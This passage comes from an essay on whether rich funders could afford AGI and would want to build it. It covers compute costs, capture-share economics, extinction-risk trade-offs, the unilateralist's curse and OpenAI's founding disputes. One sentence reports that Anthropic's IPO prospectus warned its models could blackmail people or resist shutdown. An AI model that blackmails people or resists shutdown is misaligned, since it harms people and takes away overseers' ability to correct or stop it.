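These prices are for a funder that wants to be among the first. Reaching the same point a few years later costs much less, partly because a follower that knows which of the leader's experiments succeeded can skip many of those that failed. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work, not to the final training runs of the models it released.

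The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the last training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about $5.6 million of computing at rental prices. This figure left out earlier research and failed trials, and DeepSeek already had skilled staff and thousands of chips, so it was not the full cost of starting from nothing. Many people nonetheless compared it with the billions that American companies were spending.

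Computing also gets cheaper while a follower waits. Gwern's 2020 forecast implies that its price halves about every sixteen months. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $130 million in four years. Better software can cut costs even faster. Meta expects its AI agent, Muse, to become more than ten times as cost-efficient to run within a year, although this is the company's forecast about its own product.

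A medium-sized state or a rich person could probably afford to have an AGI eventually, even if neither could afford to build the first one. How much they would save depends on how much the first builder shares. If the first builder publishes nothing and refuses to sell access, a follower will have to repeat more of the experiments. The follower may also fall further behind if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research. For a funder that mainly fears a rival's decisive strategic advantage, a cheap AGI that arrives four years late may be worth very little.

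### What money cannot buy quickly

Even the richest funders have to wait for computing capacity. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it wanted less capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Amazon is installing more than two million AI chips a year, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers were taking up the capacity almost as fast as the company could install it.

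The leading companies have also reserved much of what factories and power suppliers will produce. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has commitments of $1.08 trillion stretching past 2031. Most of this is for equipment and other purchases under long-term agreements, and the rest is mainly for leases that have not yet begun. A new funder with the same amount of cash would have to wait behind these companies. It could outbid others for some chips, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

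A government that had the chips would have to keep replacing them. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35% goes on data centres, some of which last as long as forty. Spending $140 billion in a single year would give a government a good start, but it would need to keep paying to stay at the frontier.

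Electricity can take longer to get than chips. A large AI data centre may use as much power as a city, and a funder may have to wait years for a grid connection or a new power station. Skilled staff are also scarce. A rich newcomer can hire them from a rival, and Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers do little to increase the number of experienced researchers in the short run.

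Permission may be the hardest thing for a wealthy project to get. A local council can refuse permission for a data centre, and a government can forbid the sale of chips for it. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, whose government could easily pay for them. A smaller state that wanted to build AGI against American wishes could face the same obstacle, even if it had a large sovereign wealth fund.

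## Would a rich funder gain enough to have a motive?

A funder that can obtain the money, the chips and the permits still needs a reason to use them, and the most obvious one is profit. For a funder acting alone, the expected gain from trying to build AGI is

expected gain = p × s × W − c − (1 − p) × L

where p is the chance that all goes well, s is the capture share (the part of the AGI's value that goes to whoever paid for it), W is the total value the AGI creates for everyone, and c is the cost of the attempt. L is what the funder itself loses, on top of the cost, if the attempt fails. It has to be an average, because many failures would cost the funder only the money it had spent, while a few could ruin a company or kill its owner.

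Suppose AGI would be worth $10 trillion a year, a little under a third of American GDP, for ten years, or $100 trillion in all. The funder keeps 2.2% of this, has an even chance of success and spends $1 trillion, which is about seven years of capital expenditure at Meta's 2026 rate. A failure costs it another $200 billion on average. Ignoring interest, its expected income and expected costs are both $1.1 trillion, so it breaks even. The table shows what happens when one number changes and the others stay the same.

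| Change | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| None | $0 |
| The funder keeps 1% of the value | −$0.6 trillion |
| The funder keeps 10% of the value | +$3.9 trillion |
| The chance of success is 25% | −$0.6 trillion |
| The chance of success is 75% | +$0.6 trillion |
| AGI is worth twice as much | +$1.1 trillion |
| The attempt costs half as much | +$0.5 trillion |
| A failure costs nothing extra | +$0.1 trillion |

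The capture share affects the result most, because a funder has little idea whether it will keep 1% of the value or 10%. By comparison, the gain would be only $1.2 trillion if success were certain, and $1 trillion if the attempt cost nothing. The total value has the same weight in the formula and may be just as uncertain, but a funder can do more to control its capture share, for example by keeping its methods secret.

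L matters little to a company's shareholders, who can lose no more than they paid for their shares. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models could blackmail people, resist shutdown or create "existential risks" to society, according to a report in The Register quoted by Tsai (*Anthropic S-1*, 2026). Investors still bought a record $81.3 billion of shares when the company went public in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

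The formula also leaves out harm to everyone else. American economists typically value a life at about $10 million, so a 1% chance of killing everyone in the United States has an expected cost of about $34 trillion. Almost none of that would appear in a funder's L, so an attempt can be a good investment for the funder even if it is terrible for the world.

### How much of the value do innovators keep?

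The 2.2% figure comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who studied American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of his work, reports his estimate that innovators keep about 7% of the benefit of a new technology in its first year, and that their profits from it then shrink by 20% a year as patents expire, rivals copy the idea and better products appear. The 7% falls to 3.6% after three years and less than 1% after ten. Over an innovation's life, innovators keep about 2.2% of its value, and most of the rest reaches customers as lower prices. On $10 trillion a year, 2.2% is $220 billion.

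Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average across very different industries. Weather forecasters keep almost none of the value of a better method because the knowledge is public, while a drug company with a strong patent can keep a large part. Nordhaus also counted only profits above the normal return on an investment, so a data centre that earns an ordinary return adds nothing to the 2.2%, even though its owner recovers its cost. The formula subtracts the whole cost again, so it understates the gain to a funder that spends mostly on buildings and chips.

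Nordhaus used the internet boom of the late 1990s to show what can happen when investors misjudge how much of the value of innovation companies keep. He assumed that faster productivity growth in computing and related industries initially added about $75 billion a year in value. If the companies could keep 90% of such gains, their shares should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they kept only the share he had found in the wider economy, the rise should have been about $400 billion. He suspected that this difference explained part of the bubble.

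### What do AI companies keep?

Copying could leave AI developers with a smaller share of the value they create than Nordhaus's average, since followers can build similar models for less. Some followers also give their models away. DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with enough computers can run it without paying DeepSeek. A company that charges for a similar model has to offer something better or cut its price.

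Anthropic already faces some pressure on prices. Its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million over the same period. This is a modest loss for a company growing so fast, but it happened while customers wanted more computing than anyone could supply. Prices may fall much further when capacity is plentiful.

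Suppliers take a large part of what customers do pay. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on computing capacity rented on expensive short-term contracts. Nolan puts its operating margin at 15%, down from 19% a quarter earlier, when share-based pay and some charitable donations are excluded. The company's headline losses are much larger, but they are a poor measure of its business. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months of the year, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge related to its financing, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

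OpenAI was further from profit in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts in which OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's computing. A funder that owns both a laboratory and the computers can keep money that an independent laboratory must pay to a supplier, so the big cloud companies have a stronger financial motive than someone who funds only a laboratory.

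There are also reasons to expect a higher share than Nordhaus found. Few funders can afford the data centres for a frontier model, whereas almost anyone with a good idea could start an internet company in the 1990s. A laboratory can also sell its model's answers without revealing how the model works, while a company that sells a machine lets rivals take it apart. If a leading AI speeds up its maker's research, the maker's lead could last longer than a patent.

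Investors appear to expect large profits. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, but before research spending. PitchBook calculated that a valuation of $965 billion would make sense if this margin stayed between 40% and 50% and revenue reached $345–450 billion in 2030. That revenue would be about four to six times the annual rate of $80 billion that Sacra, a research firm, estimated for October 2026.

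Investors then paid far more for Anthropic's shares, which opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares ended the day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which implies a value of about $1.75 trillion. If a company is worth twenty times its annual profit, Anthropic would have to earn about $88 billion a year to justify that value.

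This is less than 1% of the $10 trillion a year in the example, so investors don't have to believe that AI companies will keep an unusually large share of the value, provided AGI is worth that much. But at Nordhaus's rate the whole industry would keep $220 billion a year, enough to support only two or three companies valued as highly as Anthropic. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI are all hoping for part of the same money.

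### How much would society want to invest?

The case for spending looks much stronger for society than for a lone funder. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) presents an economic model that simulates how much an economy should invest in AI. In the model, investment buys chips and research, which increase the supply of effective computing power (the amount of computing, adjusted for better software). More of this computing power lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks and do each of them more cheaply. This raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research, which can raise output again. The model also includes limits, such as the extra cost of building factories quickly and the tasks that AI cannot yet do.

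The model calculates the best investment for a "benevolent social planner", an imaginary ruler who wants people to consume as much as possible over time. This planner counts the full value of AI, whoever receives it. In the earlier example, with an even chance of creating $100 trillion of value, the planner would pay up to $50 trillion if failure did no further harm. A funder that kept 2.2% of the value would pay at most $1.1 trillion. So if the planner in a simulation spends many times what companies spend today, that isn't evidence that the companies are making a mistake, because they may expect to keep little of the benefit.

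Epoch AI built its model around a planner to avoid guessing how AI companies will compete, but how they will compete is the most important thing for a funder to know. One optional part of the model allows for research whose benefits spread to people who did not pay for it, which lowers investment. Another allows for uncertainty about how much computing it takes to automate work. The standard version assumes that the planner can foresee everything, which no funder can do.

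Some of the model's other assumptions also favor AI. It ignores shortages of training data and starts with a fixed list of tasks, although people may invent new ones as AI takes over the old ones. On the other hand, it leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI. These simplifications make its exact figures unreliable, but a more realistic version would still show the gap between the planner's gain and the funder's.

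### Did financial markets expect AGI?

Lenders and borrowers also reveal something about how much value people expect from AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if people expected advanced AI soon, real interest rates (interest rates after subtracting inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have less reason still. Lenders would then have to offer savers a higher rate. A standard formula from economics captures both effects:

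real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × growth rate + yearly risk of extinction

Here γ measures how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. If impatience adds 1%, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3% with growth of 2% a year and 11% with growth of 10%. Adding a 5% yearly risk of extinction to the case with 2% growth raises the rate to 8%.

In an earlier version of the argument, Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or financial markets were badly underestimating it. If markets were underestimating it, a confident funder would have an additional reason to act, because it could borrow cheaply from people who do not see AGI coming, which lowers c, and buy land, power contracts and shares in chipmakers before their prices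 rise.

Interest rates are weaker evidence than the formula implies. People who fear extinction may keep saving, because their savings will matter only if they survive. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For instance, if AI brought treatments that no money can buy today, people might save more to afford them, which would push interest rates down. Low rates are also consistent with investors seeing some chance of AGI and some chance of decades of stagnation.

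Share prices are more recent evidence than the interest rates of 2023, and they suggest more optimism. But buyers of Anthropic's shares need not expect AGI on the strict definition, because the revenue in PitchBook's calculation could come from AI that does a lot of programming and office work but is much worse than a capable human at other things.

### Would a rich person take the risk?

A billionaire may care less about becoming richer than about staying alive. The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI. (He is not the Jones who wrote about an AI overhang in 2020.)

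In his simplest example, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to the average American, or roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. Using the AI is worthwhile as long as this multiple is below 10, the growth rate divided by the risk. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra income.

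How soon it reaches 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is only 5, and the average American should not start at all.

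Jones's 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, also considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or makes life permanently better. The table gives the paper's figures for the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. Longer life here means that AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite income and longer life |
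|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, money can improve a year of life only up to a limit, so even infinite income adds little for someone who already lives well. The value of living more years isn't limited in this way. A person who weighs longer life against extinction is comparing one chance of dying with another, and the value of money barely affects that comparison.

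The prospect of longer life makes the most difference for the rich. With γ set to 2, Jones's formulas imply that a person who consumes ten times as much as the average American should accept only a 0.7% risk of extinction for infinite income, compared with 7.1% for the average person. If the AI would also double life expectancy, the figures rise to about 25% and 30%. Jones designed these formulas for a whole society, so they are only a rough guide to one person's choice. They still suggest that a selfish billionaire who expects only more money from AGI should be very cautious, but that one who expects it to cure ageing might reasonably accept much more risk.

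Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument about longer life much further. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom supposes that it would let people keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. Building it at a risk x of killing everyone increases life expectancy if

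(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Almost all of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom argues that if safety research is reducing the risk, waiting can save more lives than are lost through the delay. He therefore does not conclude that people should build AGI as fast as possible whatever the danger, though in most of his examples the best delay is at most a few years. He often favours moving quickly until AGI is available and then pausing for some months or longer before using it widely, because researchers could learn most about its safety by testing the real system.

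How long it is best to wait also depends on the person. Suppose that using AGI today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone. Someone with a 5% chance of dying in the next year should want to wait a year only if research would cut the AGI risk by at least 4 percentage points. For someone with a 0.2% chance of dying, a cut of 0.2 points would be enough. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to want AGI sooner than people who are young and comfortable. A rich funder in good health has little reason to hurry, but an ageing one may have a strong reason.

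Bostrom's paper considers only the interests of people now alive. Critics object that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. According to a reply in the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the paper examines this view without endorsing it all things considered. The view may still describe a selfish funder fairly well. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole.

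A rich funder who wants to live longer could instead pay for anti-ageing research directly, without risking extinction. Bostrom accepts that if effective anti-ageing treatments were on the way without AGI, it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years for safer AI, but he does not estimate how likely such treatments are.

Even a funder who wants AGI for this reason may prefer to let someone else pay. If another builder's AI cures ageing, the funder can probably buy the treatment. Paying for AGI helps the funder only if it makes AGI arrive sooner or makes it safer. If spending $100 billion made AGI arrive three months sooner, a billionaire with a 5% yearly chance of dying would improve their chance of living to see it by just over one percentage point.

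### Would one funder's restraint matter?

Even if most funders decide that AGI is not worth the risk, one that disagrees may go ahead. When any one of many actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens, so harmful steps happen too often. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that it can occur even if every actor wants only the common good.

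Suppose that twenty funders could each build AGI, that doing so would be a mistake, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that all twenty hold back is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so there is an 88% chance that at least one goes ahead. If one funder resolves never to build AGI, that chance falls by only about one percentage point. If fifteen do so, it is still 41%.

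*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions. The winner of an auction may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a funder that is alone in wanting to build AGI should ask what the others have noticed. Their refusal is weaker evidence against the project if they could not afford it or would have kept less of the value.

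The 88% figure assumes that funders make their mistakes independently, as Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* states. Real funders read the same research, hire from the same laboratories and watch one another. If all twenty always reached the same judgement, the chance of a mistake would be only 10%. If they formed five independent groups of four whose members always agreed, it would be 41%. Shared opinions can therefore make a lone optimist less likely to go ahead, as doubts about scaling may have done before 2020. But if funders share a mistaken optimism, many will go ahead at once.

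If only four funders can afford an attempt, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 34%. High costs therefore give some protection, but it may not last, because following the leaders gets cheaper over time and funders can change their minds. Four funders that each make an independent decision every year for five years have as many chances to go wrong as twenty funders that decide once. A rival's attempt may also change funders' decisions by making it seem more dangerous to hold back.

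Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage actors from going ahead alone. A group could vote, or its members could agree to defer to the majority. But the same arithmetic applies to good projects. If AGI were worth building and each of twenty funders had a 10% chance of recognising this, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this argument to defend independent action, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support conformity. OpenAI trained GPT-3 while larger laboratories doubted that scaling would work. A rule that required it to wait for Google to agree would have delayed language models, perhaps by years. People who disagree about the dangers of AGI will also disagree about whether that delay would have been a loss.

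## What reasons have actual funders given?

Calculations of profit and survival can show what a selfish, clear-headed funder ought to want. Actual funders have also cited curiosity, the good of humanity and, very often, the fear that somebody worse would build AGI first. OpenAI's founding is the best-documented case, because the founders argued by email about why to build AGI and who should control it, and many of those emails became public as a result of their later falling-out.

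### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then running the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, and that in that case it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, includes the message. Altman suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, and the researchers would earn what they might have earned at a successful start-up. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

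This defensive motive depends on believing that someone will build AGI whatever you do, that it matters who does so first, and that you would handle it better than the current leader. The last belief is the weakest, because almost any funder can hold it about itself. The first was more reasonable than the general lack of spending before 2020 might suggest, because in 2014 Google had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that was openly trying to build AGI.

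Musk feared DeepMind more than Altman did. According to Walter Isaacson's biography, Musk had tried to arrange a rival bid to stop Google from buying the laboratory. In February 2016 he told his co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world". He thought its chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. This is sensible advice for one company, but if every builder follows it, each will rush because it thinks its rivals are further ahead than they are.

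OpenAI's founders wanted to counter concentrated power by spreading AI widely, but their plan for governing it was less democratic. Altman proposed that when it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people would decide: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed, but the board never took that form.

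The mission also helped OpenAI hire. OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year, then raised the offers by $100,000 the day after the launch because DeepMind was preparing counter-offers. One researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Some researchers evidently gave up a lot of money to join, which is better evidence of idealism than anything in the launch announcement.

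### How far did donations go?

OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations. Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment because he thought a smaller figure would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others did not give. After Musk first sued the company, OpenAI (2024) published its account of what happened next. The table combines figures from that account with others from emails that OpenAI (2024) released nine months later.

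| Date | Sum | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 | $100 million | What Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman first planned to raise |
| Late 2015 | $1 billion | The commitment Musk wanted to announce |
| July 2017 | Less than $10 billion | Ilya Sutskever's estimate of all the hardware needed for AGI |
| January 2018 | $1 billion, growing quickly | The budget OpenAI expected if it joined Tesla |
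| December 2018 | "Billions per year" | What Musk thought OpenAI needed to stay relevant |
| By March 2024 | Under $45 million from Musk, over $90 million from others | What the nonprofit had actually received in gifts |

The founders raised their estimates in 2017 after working on a program to play the video game Dota 2. Sutskever, who led the research, told Musk that large clusters of chips had once been useful mainly for running many experiments at once, so a university could compete with Google. He said researchers had since learned to use hundreds of chips for a single experiment, and a competitive laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 within a year, for at most about $18 million. He also thought the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion, an amount Alphabet now spends in under three weeks.

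Donors were unlikely to give even that much. In January 2018 Brockman reported that the people he and Sutskever had approached had an appetite for donations, but a "very large appetite for investments". This makes sense, because donors can free-ride on one another's gifts, while an investor gets a share of the profits. In 2019 Microsoft promised OpenAI $1 billion, about seven times what the nonprofit received in gifts over its first eight years.

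Philanthropy might have paid for more than this small total. Musk withheld money during the negotiations, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries instead. If the founders had stayed friends, Musk might have given far more. But Forbes put his fortune at about $20 billion in 2018, so he could not have given away billions a year for long.

### Who would be in charge?

By the summer of 2017 the founders agreed that OpenAI probably needed a for-profit company. When Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, Brockman outlined a sequence in his reply, from nonprofit to business to "Government project (when: ??)".

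OpenAI's founders could not agree on who would run the business. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own more than half the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but said this would change quickly. He imagined a board that would grow to perhaps sixteen people, on which he would have about 25% of the influence. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman objected by email. They said Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but had shown in the negotiations that absolute control was extremely important to him. They argued that since all of them feared Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", it made no sense to build a structure that would let Musk do the same.

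Sutskever and Brockman also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, whether AGI was really his main motivation, and how it related to his political goals. They admitted that hopes of a financial return within two or three years had kept them from raising the question of control earlier.

Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said he would give no more money until they committed to the nonprofit, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up.

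Nobody in this dispute openly wanted an AGI that served one person, but a promise to give up control later is hard to trust when AGI might make its owner too powerful to be held to it. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman also recalled that when the others asked what would happen to OpenAI if Musk died, Musk said that perhaps he should pass it to his children. Altman was Musk's opponent in court, but the 2017 emails support the main point of his testimony, that the others doubted Musk would ever give up control.

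Musk then suggested that OpenAI join his car company, Tesla, which he thought was the only organisation that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google". OpenAI's staff did not want to work there. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018, and in 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI. By then another group had left OpenAI over disagreements about its direction and founded Anthropic. Fear of one company controlling AGI had therefore helped to create OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which were all trying to build it. This made a monopoly less likely but gave every company building AGI more rivals to fear.

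In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, a compromise between charity and business in which the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company and could cancel all the shares if safety required it. The board first made serious use of its authority over management in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Fortune (2025) reports that investors then told Altman they never again wanted the nonprofit's board to be able to endanger their money. OpenAI finished converting to a more conventional company in October 2025, and its nonprofit foundation now owns less than a quarter of the shares. The founders had designed the cap to put the mission ahead of investors' interests, but investors could demand a change because OpenAI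 needed their capital.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued, saying that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit he had funded. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit, and that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that after a three-week trial in California, a jury took two hours to find that he had filed his claims too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the case. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

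He had a point about what the verdict covered, since the jurors answered questions only about the time limit and did not decide the allegations themselves (The Decoder, 2026). The verdict is therefore no evidence about whether the founders were sincere, and the documents are much more useful for judging that.

Some of the most revealing reasons come from Brockman's private notes, quoted at length in Roytburg's *Musk vs. Altman* (2026). In September 2017 he wrote that this was the only chance to escape Musk's control, and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that if it became a business three months later, "it was a lie"; the change took sixteen months. His stake was worth almost $30 billion when he testified, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back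 $29 Billion* (2026).

Brockman seems to have wanted to benefit humanity as well as to become very rich. In the same month that he wondered in his notes how to make a billion dollars, he and Sutskever told Musk they would happily give up their shares and make themselves easy to fire if it meant they could keep working with him. That offer may be weaker evidence than the notes, since they needed Musk's money and Brockman had no reason to flatter anybody in his notes. But he also complained in the notes that Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", which suggests he cared about more than money. A funder or founder with both aims doesn't have to choose between them until they conflict, and at OpenAI they did not conflict openly until the nonprofit ran short of money.

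### DeepMind, DeepSeek, Meta and GoodAI

DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI before they had any rivals to worry about. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in 2010, and Hassabis described their plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. They sold the company to Google less than four years later for a reported £400 million. Aguirre's *Who's Involved?* quotes Hassabis as saying that the agreement included a commitment to continue research into general AI. Hassabis has said in interviews that he could have spent much of his career building a business large enough to pay for the research, but that Google already had one.

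Legg shows that a builder can take the dangers seriously and still go ahead. In a 2011 interview on the website LessWrong, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". As part of the sale, the founders got Google to promise to set up an ethics board and not to use their technology for military purposes. They then spent years seeking more legal independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. Like OpenAI's founders, they had given up some control in exchange for money and found that control hard to regain.

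Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in interviews in 2023 and 2024 that he decided to pursue general AI out of curiosity, and that it would be hard to make a purely commercial case for basic research. He had made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to trade shares and had bought about 10,000 advanced chips before the United States restricted their export. He compared the chips to a piano, which a family buys because it can afford one and because people in the house are eager to play.

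Liang looked for the same motive in the people he hired. Most were recent graduates or had only a few years' experience, and he said he valued curiosity and passion more than a long record. He also said that China had followed other countries' innovations for decades and should start contributing instead of free-riding. DeepSeek's early conduct is consistent with this. It relied on High-Flyer's money instead of outside investors and gave its models away. Liang also saw a practical benefit in openness. He thought secrecy protected a company only temporarily, and that a reputation for open research would attract talented staff.

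Mark Zuckerberg's reason is closer to an insurance calculation. In September 2025 he said on the Access podcast that it would be "very unfortunate" if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that he thought preparing too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence arrived in three years and Meta had planned for a later arrival, the company would be badly placed for what he expected to be the most important technology in history. Suppose that being late would cost Meta $1 trillion and that spending an extra $200 billion would prevent this. The extra spending would be worthwhile if the chance of an early arrival were above 20%.

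The weakness of this argument is that how well placed Meta is depends on what its competitors do. If Google, Microsoft and Amazon reason as Zuckerberg does and each spend another $200 billion, Meta may end up no better placed than before. Zuckerberg is still unusually free to act on his view, because shareholders who disagree can sell their shares but cannot overrule him.

Marek Rosa, a video game developer based in the Czech Republic, worried about this kind of contest while taking part in it. In 2015 he announced he was putting $10 million of his own money into GoodAI, a Prague company whose stated mission was to develop general AI "as fast as possible" to help humanity and understand the universe. In 2018 GoodAI offered $15,000 in prizes for ideas on how to avoid an AI race. Foresight Institute's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), a report on coordination between great powers, lists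 Olga Afanasjeva of GoodAI as a participant.

A developer can try to build AGI as fast as possible and still want to avoid a careless race, if the developers who go fast are also careful. But Rosa's rivals could also claim to be careful. His $10 million was a very large personal bet by most standards, but it would now pay for about half an hour of Alphabet's capital expenditure, and GoodAI never became a frontier laboratory.

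### Surveys of AGI projects

The famous cases may not be typical. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research organisation, twice tried to find every active AGI project and record its stated goals. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72. Much of the increase came from better searching, which turned up many projects the first survey had missed. Both totals are lower bounds.

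This is consistent with the claim that few funders tried to build AGI before 2020, because most of the projects were small, and many were university groups with far smaller budgets than DeepMind or OpenAI. Very few people would pay for a large attempt, although many wanted to build AGI.

The surveys sorted projects by their published goals. A humanitarian goal meant benefiting people in general, an intellectual goal meant advancing knowledge for its own sake, and profit was a separate category. In 2017 academic projects tended to state intellectual goals, and corporate projects humanitarian ones. Most corporate projects did not mention profit in either survey, but Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that many of the companies presumably wanted it anyway. The share of projects that stated humanitarian goals is therefore best read as a measure of what companies thought they should say.

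These surveys are now out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated them on the same scale. Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has compiled a more recent list of companies that openly say they intend to build AGI or superintelligence, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The list is far shorter than the surveys because it includes only companies that state this aim explicitly, so comparing the totals would not show whether the number of builders has fallen. But it concentrates on the organisations that matter most today, and a count that gives a university group the same weight as Google is a poor guide to who might succeed.

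### Public statements and private documents

People who raise money and hire researchers have good reasons to sound idealistic. In January 2024, Zuckerberg told The Verge that Meta was aiming for general intelligence partly because its products would need it, and added that many of the best researchers wanted to work on ambitious problems. Announcing such a goal would help a company recruit those researchers whether or not the announcement was sincere.

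OpenAI's early openness had a similar double purpose. In public, the founders spoke of sharing their research with the world. In January 2016, Sutskever privately told the others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to AGI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup". Two months later, Brockman partly acknowledged this in a draft answer for the magazine Wired. He wrote that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, but he gave only safety as a reason and did not mention recruitment.

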